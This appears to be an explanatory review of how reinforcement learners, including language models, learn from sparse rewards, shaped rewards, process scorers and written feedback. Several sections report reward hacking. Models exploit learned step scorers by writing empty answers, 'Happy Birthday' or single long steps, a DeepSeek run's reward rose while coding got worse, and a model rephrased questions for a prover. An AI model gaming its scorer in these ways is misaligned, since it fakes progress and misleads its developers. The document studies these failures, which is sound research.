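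The teacher can prevent this by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the praise, but most people did neither. When 39 people each judged single steps by a series of different dogs, 36 of them gave rewards that would have earned a dog a net reward for walking in a loop. The researchers checked this partly against the participants' own opinions about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. In another experiment, a single dog improved from day to day whatever the teacher did. Teachers gradually reduced their rewards for steps along the path, but were still giving them after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days.

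The most informative experiments let people train real learning algorithms, with 180 participants in each of three versions. Some algorithms maximized reward. Others used Bayesian inference to work out which policy the teacher had in mind:

P(policy | history) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback 1 | policy) × P(feedback 2 | policy) × …

The learner starts with a probability for each possible policy. After feedback on each step, it raises the probability of policies under which a teacher would have given that feedback, and lowers the rest. This grid has 2,592 policies. If the teacher never made a mistake, one reward for the right move on each of the four path tiles would leave only 72. Those 72 all lead straight to the house and differ only in what to do in the garden. The learners in the experiment allowed for teacher mistakes, so they needed somewhat more evidence.

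All the learners learned to stay on the path. But people taught the whole task much more successfully to the learners that interpreted feedback than to those that maximized it, which tended to exploit the rewards along the way. Teachers didn't reduce these rewards for the dogs exploiting them, and in two versions they gave some of those dogs slightly more. Learners with a world model were better at finding the most rewarding behaviour, and people generally had less success teaching them the task. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet. The reward-maximizing learners could be taught, since simulated teachers trained all of them by giving a large reward only for reaching the goal and punishing wrong turns.

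This comparison is unusually helpful for the dispute about sample efficiency because both kinds of learner got a single number after every step. The difference came from what each learner assumed about the person sending it. Someone who understands teachers can therefore get more from a scalar reward than a learner that only adds rewards up. This supports the prior-knowledge view, although the learners also used different algorithms.

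The experiments have limits. The dogs had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog might get tired of walking back and forth. Not everyone used rewards to mark correct moves, either. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that takes each reward to mean "right move" would misunderstand these rewards.

Other work supports the general idea. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment to work equally well whether it makes the offender lose something or only sends a clear message. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already built algorithms that treat a trainer's rewards as messages and account for the trainer's habits, so they can learn even when the trainer gives no feedback.

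### Telling and showing

If people already use rewards to send messages, words or demonstrations might work better. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an online game. The learner had eight seconds per round to collect shapes, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher could see the values but couldn't collect shapes for the learner. Between rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the level as the learner watched.

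The shapes were pink or blue, filled or hollow, and square or triangular, which makes eight kinds. In the simplest version, the value depended on one feature. For example, all pink shapes might be good. In harder versions, the value depended on a combination, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After ten rounds, the researchers asked each learner for the value of all eight kinds.

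Across 208 teacher-learner pairs, language worked better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A teacher who collects three filled pink triangles might be demonstrating "pink", "filled", "triangles" or the real rule, whereas one sentence can rule out the alternatives. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar advantage for language on harder tasks among simulated agents that had to invent their own language.

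In a second experiment with 284 pairs, words lost this advantage when teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. These teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help in the next round, when the objects had changed. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because most teachers played for the highest score, which they found easy, and left the learner to find the pattern, which learners found hard.

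Sumers and colleagues also totaled each learner's points over all ten rounds. If two learners end with the same knowledge, the one with more points probably acquired it sooner, so the total gives some indication of learning speed, though it doesn't measure how many rounds each method needs. By this measure, teachers who wrote without seeing the features did worse than demonstrators even on the simplest rules.

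The game's rules are easy to put into a sentence, which favours language, but learners couldn't ask questions, which made language less useful than it would normally be. Language may also help less with physical skills. Music, dance, cooking and welding have large specialist vocabularies, yet their teachers rely heavily on demonstration.

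## Designing rewards that teach faster

A teacher who can't explain a task to a machine can still reward it more often. This helps only if the extra rewards guide the machine towards completing the task, and people regularly design rewards that don't.

### A corridor with one reward

Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor with ten rows of tiles. Each row has two tiles, a solid one and a trapdoor that drops the robot back at the start. The robot gets no reward until it reaches the far end, where it gets a reward of 1 and the attempt ends.

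A robot that picks tiles at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten right in a row, and needs about 2,000 moves on average to do so for the first time. With twenty rows, the chance would be about one in a million. Until the first success every reward is 0, so a policy gradient learner strengthens none of its choices, even if it has crossed nine rows many times.

A bonus of 0.1 for every step closer to the exit rewards the robot after each right choice, so it can learn the rows one at a time, but the bonus also changes which behaviour earns the most. Crossing the corridor directly earns 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2, and then the attempt is over. A robot that steps onto the first solid tile, steps onto the next trapdoor on purpose and starts again earns 0.1 every two moves. After 40 moves, it has earned as much as it would by leaving, and it can repeat this forever.

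Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999, which is to charge as much for losing ground as the learner earned by gaining it. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising it is. The bonus for moving from s to s' is then

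F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let Φ be 0.1 for each row the robot has crossed, and let γ be 1. A step onto a solid tile still pays 0.1, but falling back to the start costs 0.1 after one row and 0.9 after nine. The pacing robot gains 0.1 and loses 0.1 on each loop, so it earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Over an attempt that goes from s₀ to s_T in T moves, each potential in between is added once and subtracted once in the discounted total. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the route taken between those two points. As a result, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, even if the potential is badly chosen (Wiewiora, 2011, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*). However, a higher potential at one exit than at another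 could draw the robot to the wrong exit. Setting the potential to 0 at every exit avoids this.

The theorem concerns which behaviour is best, not how long a learner takes to find it. Wiewiora studied learners that keep an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. For them, adding the bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to their initial estimates. Potential-based shaping therefore gives a learner prior knowledge, and that knowledge can be bad. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. That time grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and the environment has no randomness.

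The best potential would be the true value function. The reward plus the bonus would then equal the temporal-difference error, the quantity that dopamine neurons seem to track. The robot would receive a penalty immediately after a wrong choice. But a designer who knew the true value function would already have solved the task.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gave one of the first proofs about how reward shaping affects learning speed. The designer supplies a rough estimate of each situation's value, which may be too low by at most a factor of β. The learner multiplies the estimate by β and treats the result as an upper limit on the situation's value. It soon stops visiting any region whose upper limit is below what it can get elsewhere. The reward it loses while learning then depends mainly on the size of the remaining region, which can be much smaller than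 the whole environment.

In their simulations, this helped a lot when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it could ignore the other half. It helped much less in a corridor where every step forward led to the goal. Gupta and colleagues distorted the true values by a limited random factor to make their rough estimates, so these learners got much better hints than most designers could provide.

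### How well people design rewards

In practice, designers rarely use the safe formula. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Designers usually adjust such bonuses by trial and error.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people each spend an hour designing rewards. The researchers called them experts, though all but one were students, including seven undergraduates. Each had to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry. It gets hungry again right after eating, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four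 rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The plain score would have worked as a reward with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants added something to it. In 53% of cases, the final reward function no longer described the task, because the behaviour that earned the most reward did badly for at least some positions of the food and water.

One participant chose these rewards:

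| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

These rewards seem to rank the states sensibly, but they repeat the corridor mistake. The best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, earning 0.3 on every step, and never eat. About 83% of the participants reasoned by ranking states, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The people who trained Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs also gave rewards that made sense one step at a time but rewarded walking in loops, and training in the subject evidently doesn't remove this habit.

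Booth and colleagues also found that participants tuned their rewards to one algorithm. Among the participants, 22 had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least for easy positions of the food and water. Of these, 15 had earlier tried another that did far better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an agent trained with DDQN, a descendant of DQN, earned about 138,000 points over 5,000 attempts using the rewards the participant had abandoned, and about 1,000 using the rewards the participant submitted.

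A larger computer experiment supports this. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learner did with each, then changed the learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. All this evidence comes from one small game, but it suggests that if a designer tuned a reward for algorithm A, a test with that reward may make A look more sample-efficient than B only because of the tuning.

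### Rewards for finding something new

A designer who doesn't know where the goal is can't say which situations are promising, but can still reward the learner for anything new. The simplest way is to count how often the learner has taken each action in each situation and add a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the count. The bonus for the hundredth time is then a tenth of the bonus for the first. Because the bonus shrinks, it interferes less and less with the real reward.

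Counting works in a small grid, but in a video game almost no screen appears twice. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, replaced the count with a prediction error. They fed every screen to a network with fixed random weights and trained a second network to predict the first one's output. The second network makes small errors on screens similar to those it has often been trained on and large errors on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus.

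They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DQN had scored 0 on it. The new agent averaged about 8,000 points, above the human baseline of about 4,750. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 combined novelty rewards with several other techniques and became the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

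These agents learned games that earlier agents could not, but they needed an enormous amount of practice. Burda's agent played for about two billion frames, or around a year of continuous play. Agent57 needed almost 80 billion frames, or roughly 40 years of play, for its slowest game.

Gupta and colleagues explain why rewarding novelty alone can't make learning very fast. A learner that doesn't know where the reward is may have to visit every situation at least once. People can usually skip most situations because of what they already know, as Dubey and colleagues showed with an altered platform game.

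Novelty rewards can also distract a learner. Some versions reward the agent whenever it fails to predict the next screen. If a maze contains a television showing random pictures, such an agent may stop and watch, because the pictures never become predictable. Burda's method reduces this problem because its random network always gives the same output for the same screen.

### Rewards that evolution might have designed

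Biological fitness is an extremely sparse reward. An animal can't learn from how many grandchildren it will have, because most of them are born too late. It needs rewards during its life, such as the taste of sugar or relief from pain, and these can differ from fitness.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this into an experiment in 2009, and developed it further with Jonathan Sorg in 2010. They separated the fitness function, which measures how well an agent has done over its life, from the reward function it learns from. They then searched for the reward function that produced the highest fitness. Booth's grid comes from this work. Fitness there depends only on not being hungry, but Booth and colleagues report that the best reward function in the original search also took thirst into account. A hungry agent got −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Drinking therefore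 reduced the penalty, which helped the agent learn to eat.

Marblestone suspects that evolution did something similar on a much larger scale, and that the brain's many specific training signals are a main reason humans learn so efficiently. If so, developers have focused too much on learning algorithms and too little on what they should learn from.

There are several reasons for doubt. Nobody has measured how much slower people would learn without these signals. Our ancestors didn't drive cars or solve equations, so evolved rewards could help with such skills only indirectly, through something general like curiosity or the wish for approval. Booth's results also suggest that a good reward for one algorithm can be a bad one for another. If so, evolution probably adapted the brain's rewards to the brain's way of learning, and copying them into a different learner might achieve little.

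Brains differ from language models in important ways besides their evolved rewards. In his discussion with Knoche, Byrnes mentions that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a world model, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model. The ARC-AGI-3 results also count against the strong version of Marblestone's claim, since frontier models matched people's efficiency in new games without having evolved rewards. Such rewards could still explain how a child reaches that level with far less data.

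### Scoring the steps of a solution

A language model that gets one reward at the end of a long solution is in much the same position as the robot in the corridor. Process reward models are meant to help by scoring each step, which may be a line or a short paragraph.

Training such a scorer requires examples of good and bad steps. People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 judgements of single steps. The process can also be automated. A model finishes a partial solution 20 times, and a program checks the answers. If 6 of the 20 are right, the partial solution gets a value of 0.3. A scorer trained on these values is a value function, because it estimates how likely the model is to succeed from a given partial solution.

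Before 2024, automatic scoring of each step had improved training by only 1 to 2% over a single score for the whole solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that the scorers were wrong to reward a step's value, which is the chance of success after it, instead of the progress it made. A mediocre step in a promising solution can have a higher value than an excellent step in a poor one. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 55% to 50% has a higher value than one that raises it from 20% to 40%. Their method therefore rewards the change in the chance of success, much like a potential-based bonus with γ = 1.

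The designer must also choose whose chance of success to use. Using that of the model in training adds nothing, because policy gradients already push in that direction on average. Setlur and colleagues instead use the chance that a different model, which they call the prover, would finish the solution correctly.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises a model's own chance of finishing correctly from 5% to 10%. For a prover that gets four tries and needs only one to be right, the same step raises the chance of success from 19% to 34%, which is a clearer signal. A prover with 128 tries succeeds more than 99.8% of the time with or without the step, so its success rate gives almost no signal. When the researchers used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, the trained models learned merely to rephrase the question, because the prover could solve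 it from there.

They tested the method on the MATH problems with two of Google's Gemma models, which have 2 and 9 billion weights. Models trained with it needed about a sixth as many training iterations to reach the same accuracy as models trained with a score for the whole solution, and they ended more than 7 percentage points higher. They also solved many more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 tries. One reason is that a useful step can earn credit even in a failed attempt.

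The sixfold saving doesn't count the work of building the scorer. For each model, the researchers collected over 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the value of each from 20 continuations, which makes about six million continuations per model. The smaller model's whole reinforcement learning run took 10,000 iterations with batches of 32, or about 320,000 attempts. If each continuation counts as an attempt, building the scorer took far more attempts than it saved. It could still save attempts overall if developers reused it, and a scorer based on the smaller model did work best for both models.

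Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, cut each solution into segments and reward each segment for how much it contributes to a correct answer, with a penalty for excessive updates to the model. Compared with GRPO, this improved performance by about 3.7% and doubled "token efficiency", meaning that the trained model writes shorter answers. The doubling doesn't show that the model learned from less practice.

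### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the company's reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. A learned scorer also needs retraining as the model changes, and DeepSeek concluded that using one "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model earns high scores in ways nobody intended. The company also tried using a value function to guide a search through possible solutions, but this failed because the value function was hard to train. That failure supports Patel's objection to Sutskever.

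DeepSeek saw the same danger in a learned score for whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. For R1-Zero, the company based rewards only on fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning's usual practice of crediting each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. The table shows a solution from their training. The first three steps plan the solution, and the remaining six carry it out. The first error is in step 5.

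| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit, summed | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit, minimum form | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Although the solution is wrong, summing the rewards gives the planning steps large positive credit and every later step negative credit. Like the robot that learned to pace, the model is rewarded for apparent progress, so it learns to plan without ever solving anything.

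Cheng and colleagues instead judge a solution by its worst step, because one error can ruin a proof or calculation. In the exact version, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get 0. The last row of the table uses a softened version, in which bad steps count for more than good ones. This version makes all nine steps less likely and penalizes the first error most.

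With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the model did worse than before training. With the minimum form, the model reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as one trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps. That figure doesn't count the human judgements in PRM800K, which the researchers used to train the scorer.

The minimum form only delayed the exploitation. Without any checked answers, the model began exploiting the scorer at around step 270, and it ended up writing nothing or replies such as "Happy Birthday." The scorer reads from left to right, so it gave these a high score as harmless first steps, even though no solution followed.

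Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. Most of that difference comes from a set of only 40 contest questions, on which the mixture scored 82.5% and checked answers alone scored 60%. Two smaller or less specialized models also did better with the mixture, by about 3 to 4 points.

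The same experiments included a small test of Sutskever's suggestion. Training with a learned value function, which judged whether attempts went better than expected, was slightly slower than training with comparisons between attempts, though a little more stable near the end. The additional network also made the main computations take about 30% longer. This shows that adding a value function doesn't automatically make learning faster, but this one had to learn everything during one short run, so it is a poor substitute for whatever a teenager brings to a driving lesson.

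A more accurate scorer may not solve the problem, because it learns from the model's early solutions, and training then moves the model towards unusual solutions that happen to score well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still lead to a policy that does badly. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found this with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts. The agent's scores kept rising during training, while its actual success rate peaked and then fell.

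Models take longer to exploit newer scorers, but they still do. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a scorer trained on human labels with one that needs none, and a Qwen model exploited both. It learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that the scorer trained on human labels rated highly. It began exploiting the unsupervised scorer much later, and eventually wrote a single step and stopped.

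The researchers then trained another scorer with the usual supervised method, but replaced the human labels with labels from the unsupervised scorer. The empty answers disappeared, so the labels seem to matter more here than the training method. The model still exploited the new scorer by putting its entire solution into one long step. This is less harmful than an empty answer, but it leaves the scorer only one step to judge, so the feedback is sparse again.

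## Training language models on written feedback

Standard RLVR discards the error message when a program crashes. The message is hard to use because training changes a model's weights, and the text doesn't specify how to change them. Most recent methods address this by relying on pretrained models' existing ability to give better answers when their context includes useful feedback.

### Rereading an answer with the feedback in view

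Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains feedback. One round of training works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question.
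2. A program checks each attempt and returns feedback, such as a "division by zero" error with a line number. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, SDPO can use that solution as feedback too.
3. The model reads the question and the feedback, then goes through its original answer again. It writes nothing new. At each position, it gives the probabilities it would have used for the next token if it had known the feedback while writing.
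4. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards those it gives with it.

In one example, the task is to write a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so `range(1, n + 1)` ends with n and `range(1, n)` ends with n - 1. The model then recomputes the probability of each token in its answer with the feedback, but no corrected function, in its context. Most tokens keep about the same probability, and the large changes are in the tokens that set the end of the range.

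The loss that training reduces is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where x is the question, f the feedback and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer before token t. The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they match. Training treats the second set as fixed. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

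SDPO is still a policy gradient method, but it has a different advantage for each possible token at each position:

A = log [ π(token | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(token | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and the closing bracket 0.08, and that these become 0.10 and 0.85 when the model also sees the comment (the numbers are invented). SDPO then identifies the plus sign as the mistake, with an advantage of log(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2, and the bracket as the correction, with an advantage of about +2.4. GRPO would give every token in the function the same advantage, and it would give the bracket none at that position because the model didn't write it there.

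This resembles the way Karpathy said people review their own solutions.

### What the feedback added

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, using a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. SDPO raised the model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Training and testing used the same problems, with half of each problem's tests available during training, so the scores measure how well the model learned those problems rather than its general programming ability. For the same reason, the trained model's lead over the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, isn't very informative.

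The researchers also varied what the teacher could see besides the question.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, such as errors | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although these runs lasted 60 steps instead of 80. The large gain came from combining the messages with solutions the model had found itself. Showing the teacher the original answer made results worse, because the teacher tended to stay close to it.

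This experiment also partly separates the effect of dense feedback from that of rich feedback. In one version, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, but giving each token its own advantage worked better. The model therefore benefited both from the content of the feedback and from having it applied to specific tokens.

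SDPO can also help when the checker returns only pass or fail, so richer feedback isn't the whole explanation. In that case, it uses a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones. On science questions and a tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In chemistry, a 7-billion-weight Olmo model trained with SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. In biology, SDPO ended up behind GRPO with both models tested. The checker gave both methods the same kind of information, so the faster learning in chemistry must come from the algorithm.

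Prior knowledge also matters. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) and grew with model size. An older model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. A model has to understand an error message before it can learn from it, and that understanding comes from pretraining. When prior knowledge was held fixed, the better signal did help, as Karpathy's explanation predicts, but a fourfold saving is much smaller than the gaps of several thousandfold in comparisons with people.

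SDPO can also learn before the first success, when GRPO learns nothing. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained on one problem at a time. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, while repeated sampling from the unchanged model did so in 42%. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach a 22% chance of success. It also solved one problem that no other method solved, after 321 attempts. The sample is small and includes only problems that at least one method solved.

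The teacher initially solved almost none of these problems, even when given feedback. It could still detect some wrong tokens, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution. Training is unstable when the teacher changes as fast as the student. In the main coding experiment, the best accuracy was 36% when the teacher was always the newest version of the model. It was 49% when the teacher remained the original model, and about the same or slightly higher when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's.

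### Learning from a stronger model

If a stronger model is available, it can judge each token the student writes without any feedback in its prompt. This is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares it to a chess coach who grades each of a beginner's moves. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Imitating the stronger model's solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that beginners end up in.

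In one of the company's examples, a small Qwen model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The larger model gives low probability to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is likely given the text before it.

The company started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate 400,000 solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering about 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend line, the company estimates that further imitation would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score. In an earlier comparison by the Qwen team, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in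 17,920 hours.

These figures exclude the resources used to train the teacher. As in Sheng and colleagues' experiment, learning takes few resources once someone else has found the right behaviour. A company training the world's best model has no stronger teacher for it to learn from, which is the situation SDPO addresses.

A higher-scoring teacher isn't always enough, either. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher and student must have compatible reasoning patterns, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training didn't already cover. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper on the method's failures, reports that comparing single tokens works surprisingly poorly on long tasks.

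A stronger model can also write the comments. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a Qwen model with 235 billion weights criticize the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion, which then revised them. Rewarding both the first and the revised answers in the usual way improved the revisions, but on most tasks it improved the first answers little more than ordinary GRPO did. This is a problem because users generally want a good answer the first time, without a critic.

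Song and colleagues' first remedy trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. Suppose that two of eight first answers are right, and that all eight revisions are. If training subtracts the average reward of the revisions from each revision's reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. They instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of +0.75.

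The second remedy keeps the ordinary rewards and also trains the model to predict the critic's comments. This can improve the answers because a model that learns to predict criticism also learns something about what makes an answer wrong, even when all its own attempts have failed. The table shows the accuracy of first answers.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting comments |
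|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Both methods helped a great deal on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems, but only modestly on mathematics. The content of the comments mattered, since learning from revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each comment with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect". But the critic had 29 times as many weights as the learner, and the GRPO model had no access to it. Some of the improvement probably comes from the critic's knowledge of the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the learner would gain from comments by a critic no better than itself.

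### Asking for praise, and turning comments into rewards

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, took a different approach. They put the feedback an answer had received before the question, and trained the model to write that answer. At test time, they put praise before the question instead. A model that has learned the connection perfectly follows Bayes' rule:

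P(answer | question, praise) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(praise | question, answer)

Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time, and a reviewer praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer would praise 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the praised answers would be right. A model that writes answers like the praised ones would therefore also be right 69% of the time.

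The Qwen model learned how the feedback related to the quality of an answer. On MATH-500, it scored 68.5% when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. After further rounds of answering prompts that began with praise and training on new feedback, it averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. GPT-5-nano supplied both the written feedback and the scores for GRPO, which makes the comparison unusually fair, and written feedback brought almost no benefit over scores. Both methods peaked within about 30 steps.

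This method may make too little use of what the feedback says. The model learns which answers earn which comments, but unlike SDPO, it doesn't use criticism to find and correct mistakes. It can also follow praise too literally. When answers were praised for being concise, the model wrote shorter ones, which earned more of the same praise and led to even shorter answers. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

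Other methods translate written feedback into rewards. In *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), 26 people each watched an agent move across a grid and wrote a comment after every try. They could see the path the agent was meant to take, but the agent couldn't. One person approved the first two steps and added, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." A language model turned the comment into labels for individual squares, and the agent used those labels to plan its next path.

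One comment reduced the agent's error by 42%, more than a perfectly accurate reward for every square it had visited. Unlike a reward, a comment can refer to places the agent hasn't been. After four comments, about a quarter of the agents followed the path exactly. None did after four choices between pairs of paths, the kind of feedback that reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses.

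Participants needed instructions first. Without them, they wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the agent could see neither, and none of these agents learned the exact path. Even with instructions, the translation got only about 71% of the labels right. The experiment is also much simpler than training a language model, but it tests real people's comments, whereas Song's and Luo's groups used comments from models.

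In a second test, the agent had to turn a Rubik's cube until the front showed an orange X. When it was rewarded for each correct square, it got stuck with three of the five squares right. It succeeded with ten comments, because a person, unlike a fixed reward function, can see that the agent is stuck and write "the top right corner should be orange and not red".

### How a better teacher can make a student worse

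SDPO is based on the assumption that a model will improve if it moves towards a teacher that does better on average. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026) that this assumption can be false even when there are only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after SDPO's update | Student after their update |
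|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| **Average reward** | | **0.275** | **0.325** | **0.256** | **0.280** |

The teacher is better than the student overall because it gives the excellent answer more often, although it also gives the bad answer more often. SDPO's loss depends on the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each answer. The student is nine times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, so the update mainly lowers that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which starts out ten times as likely as the excellent one.

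In symbols, the update for an answer with student probability π and teacher probability π_T is

π′ = π − ηπ [ log(π/π_T) − KL ]

where η is the step size (0.1 in the table) and KL is the divergence between the two policies, about 0.768 here. For the bad answer, log(0.50/0.65) is about −0.262. The bracket is therefore −1.03, and the probability rises by 0.1 × 0.50 × 1.03, or about 0.05.

If the teacher never changed, this loss of reward would be temporary, because repeated updates would eventually make the student match the teacher and earn 0.325. In SDPO, however, the teacher's weights usually follow the student's, so a student that gets worse could make its teacher worse too. In their experiments, Hübotter and colleagues used a more balanced measure of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The proof also covers this measure, and updates that use it still lower the average reward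 in this example, though more slowly.

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose is called DistIL. It replaces the loss with the forward cross-entropy, −Σ π_T log π, which makes each answer more likely in proportion to the teacher's probability of giving it. A small update then moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher:

π′ = π + η(π_T − π)

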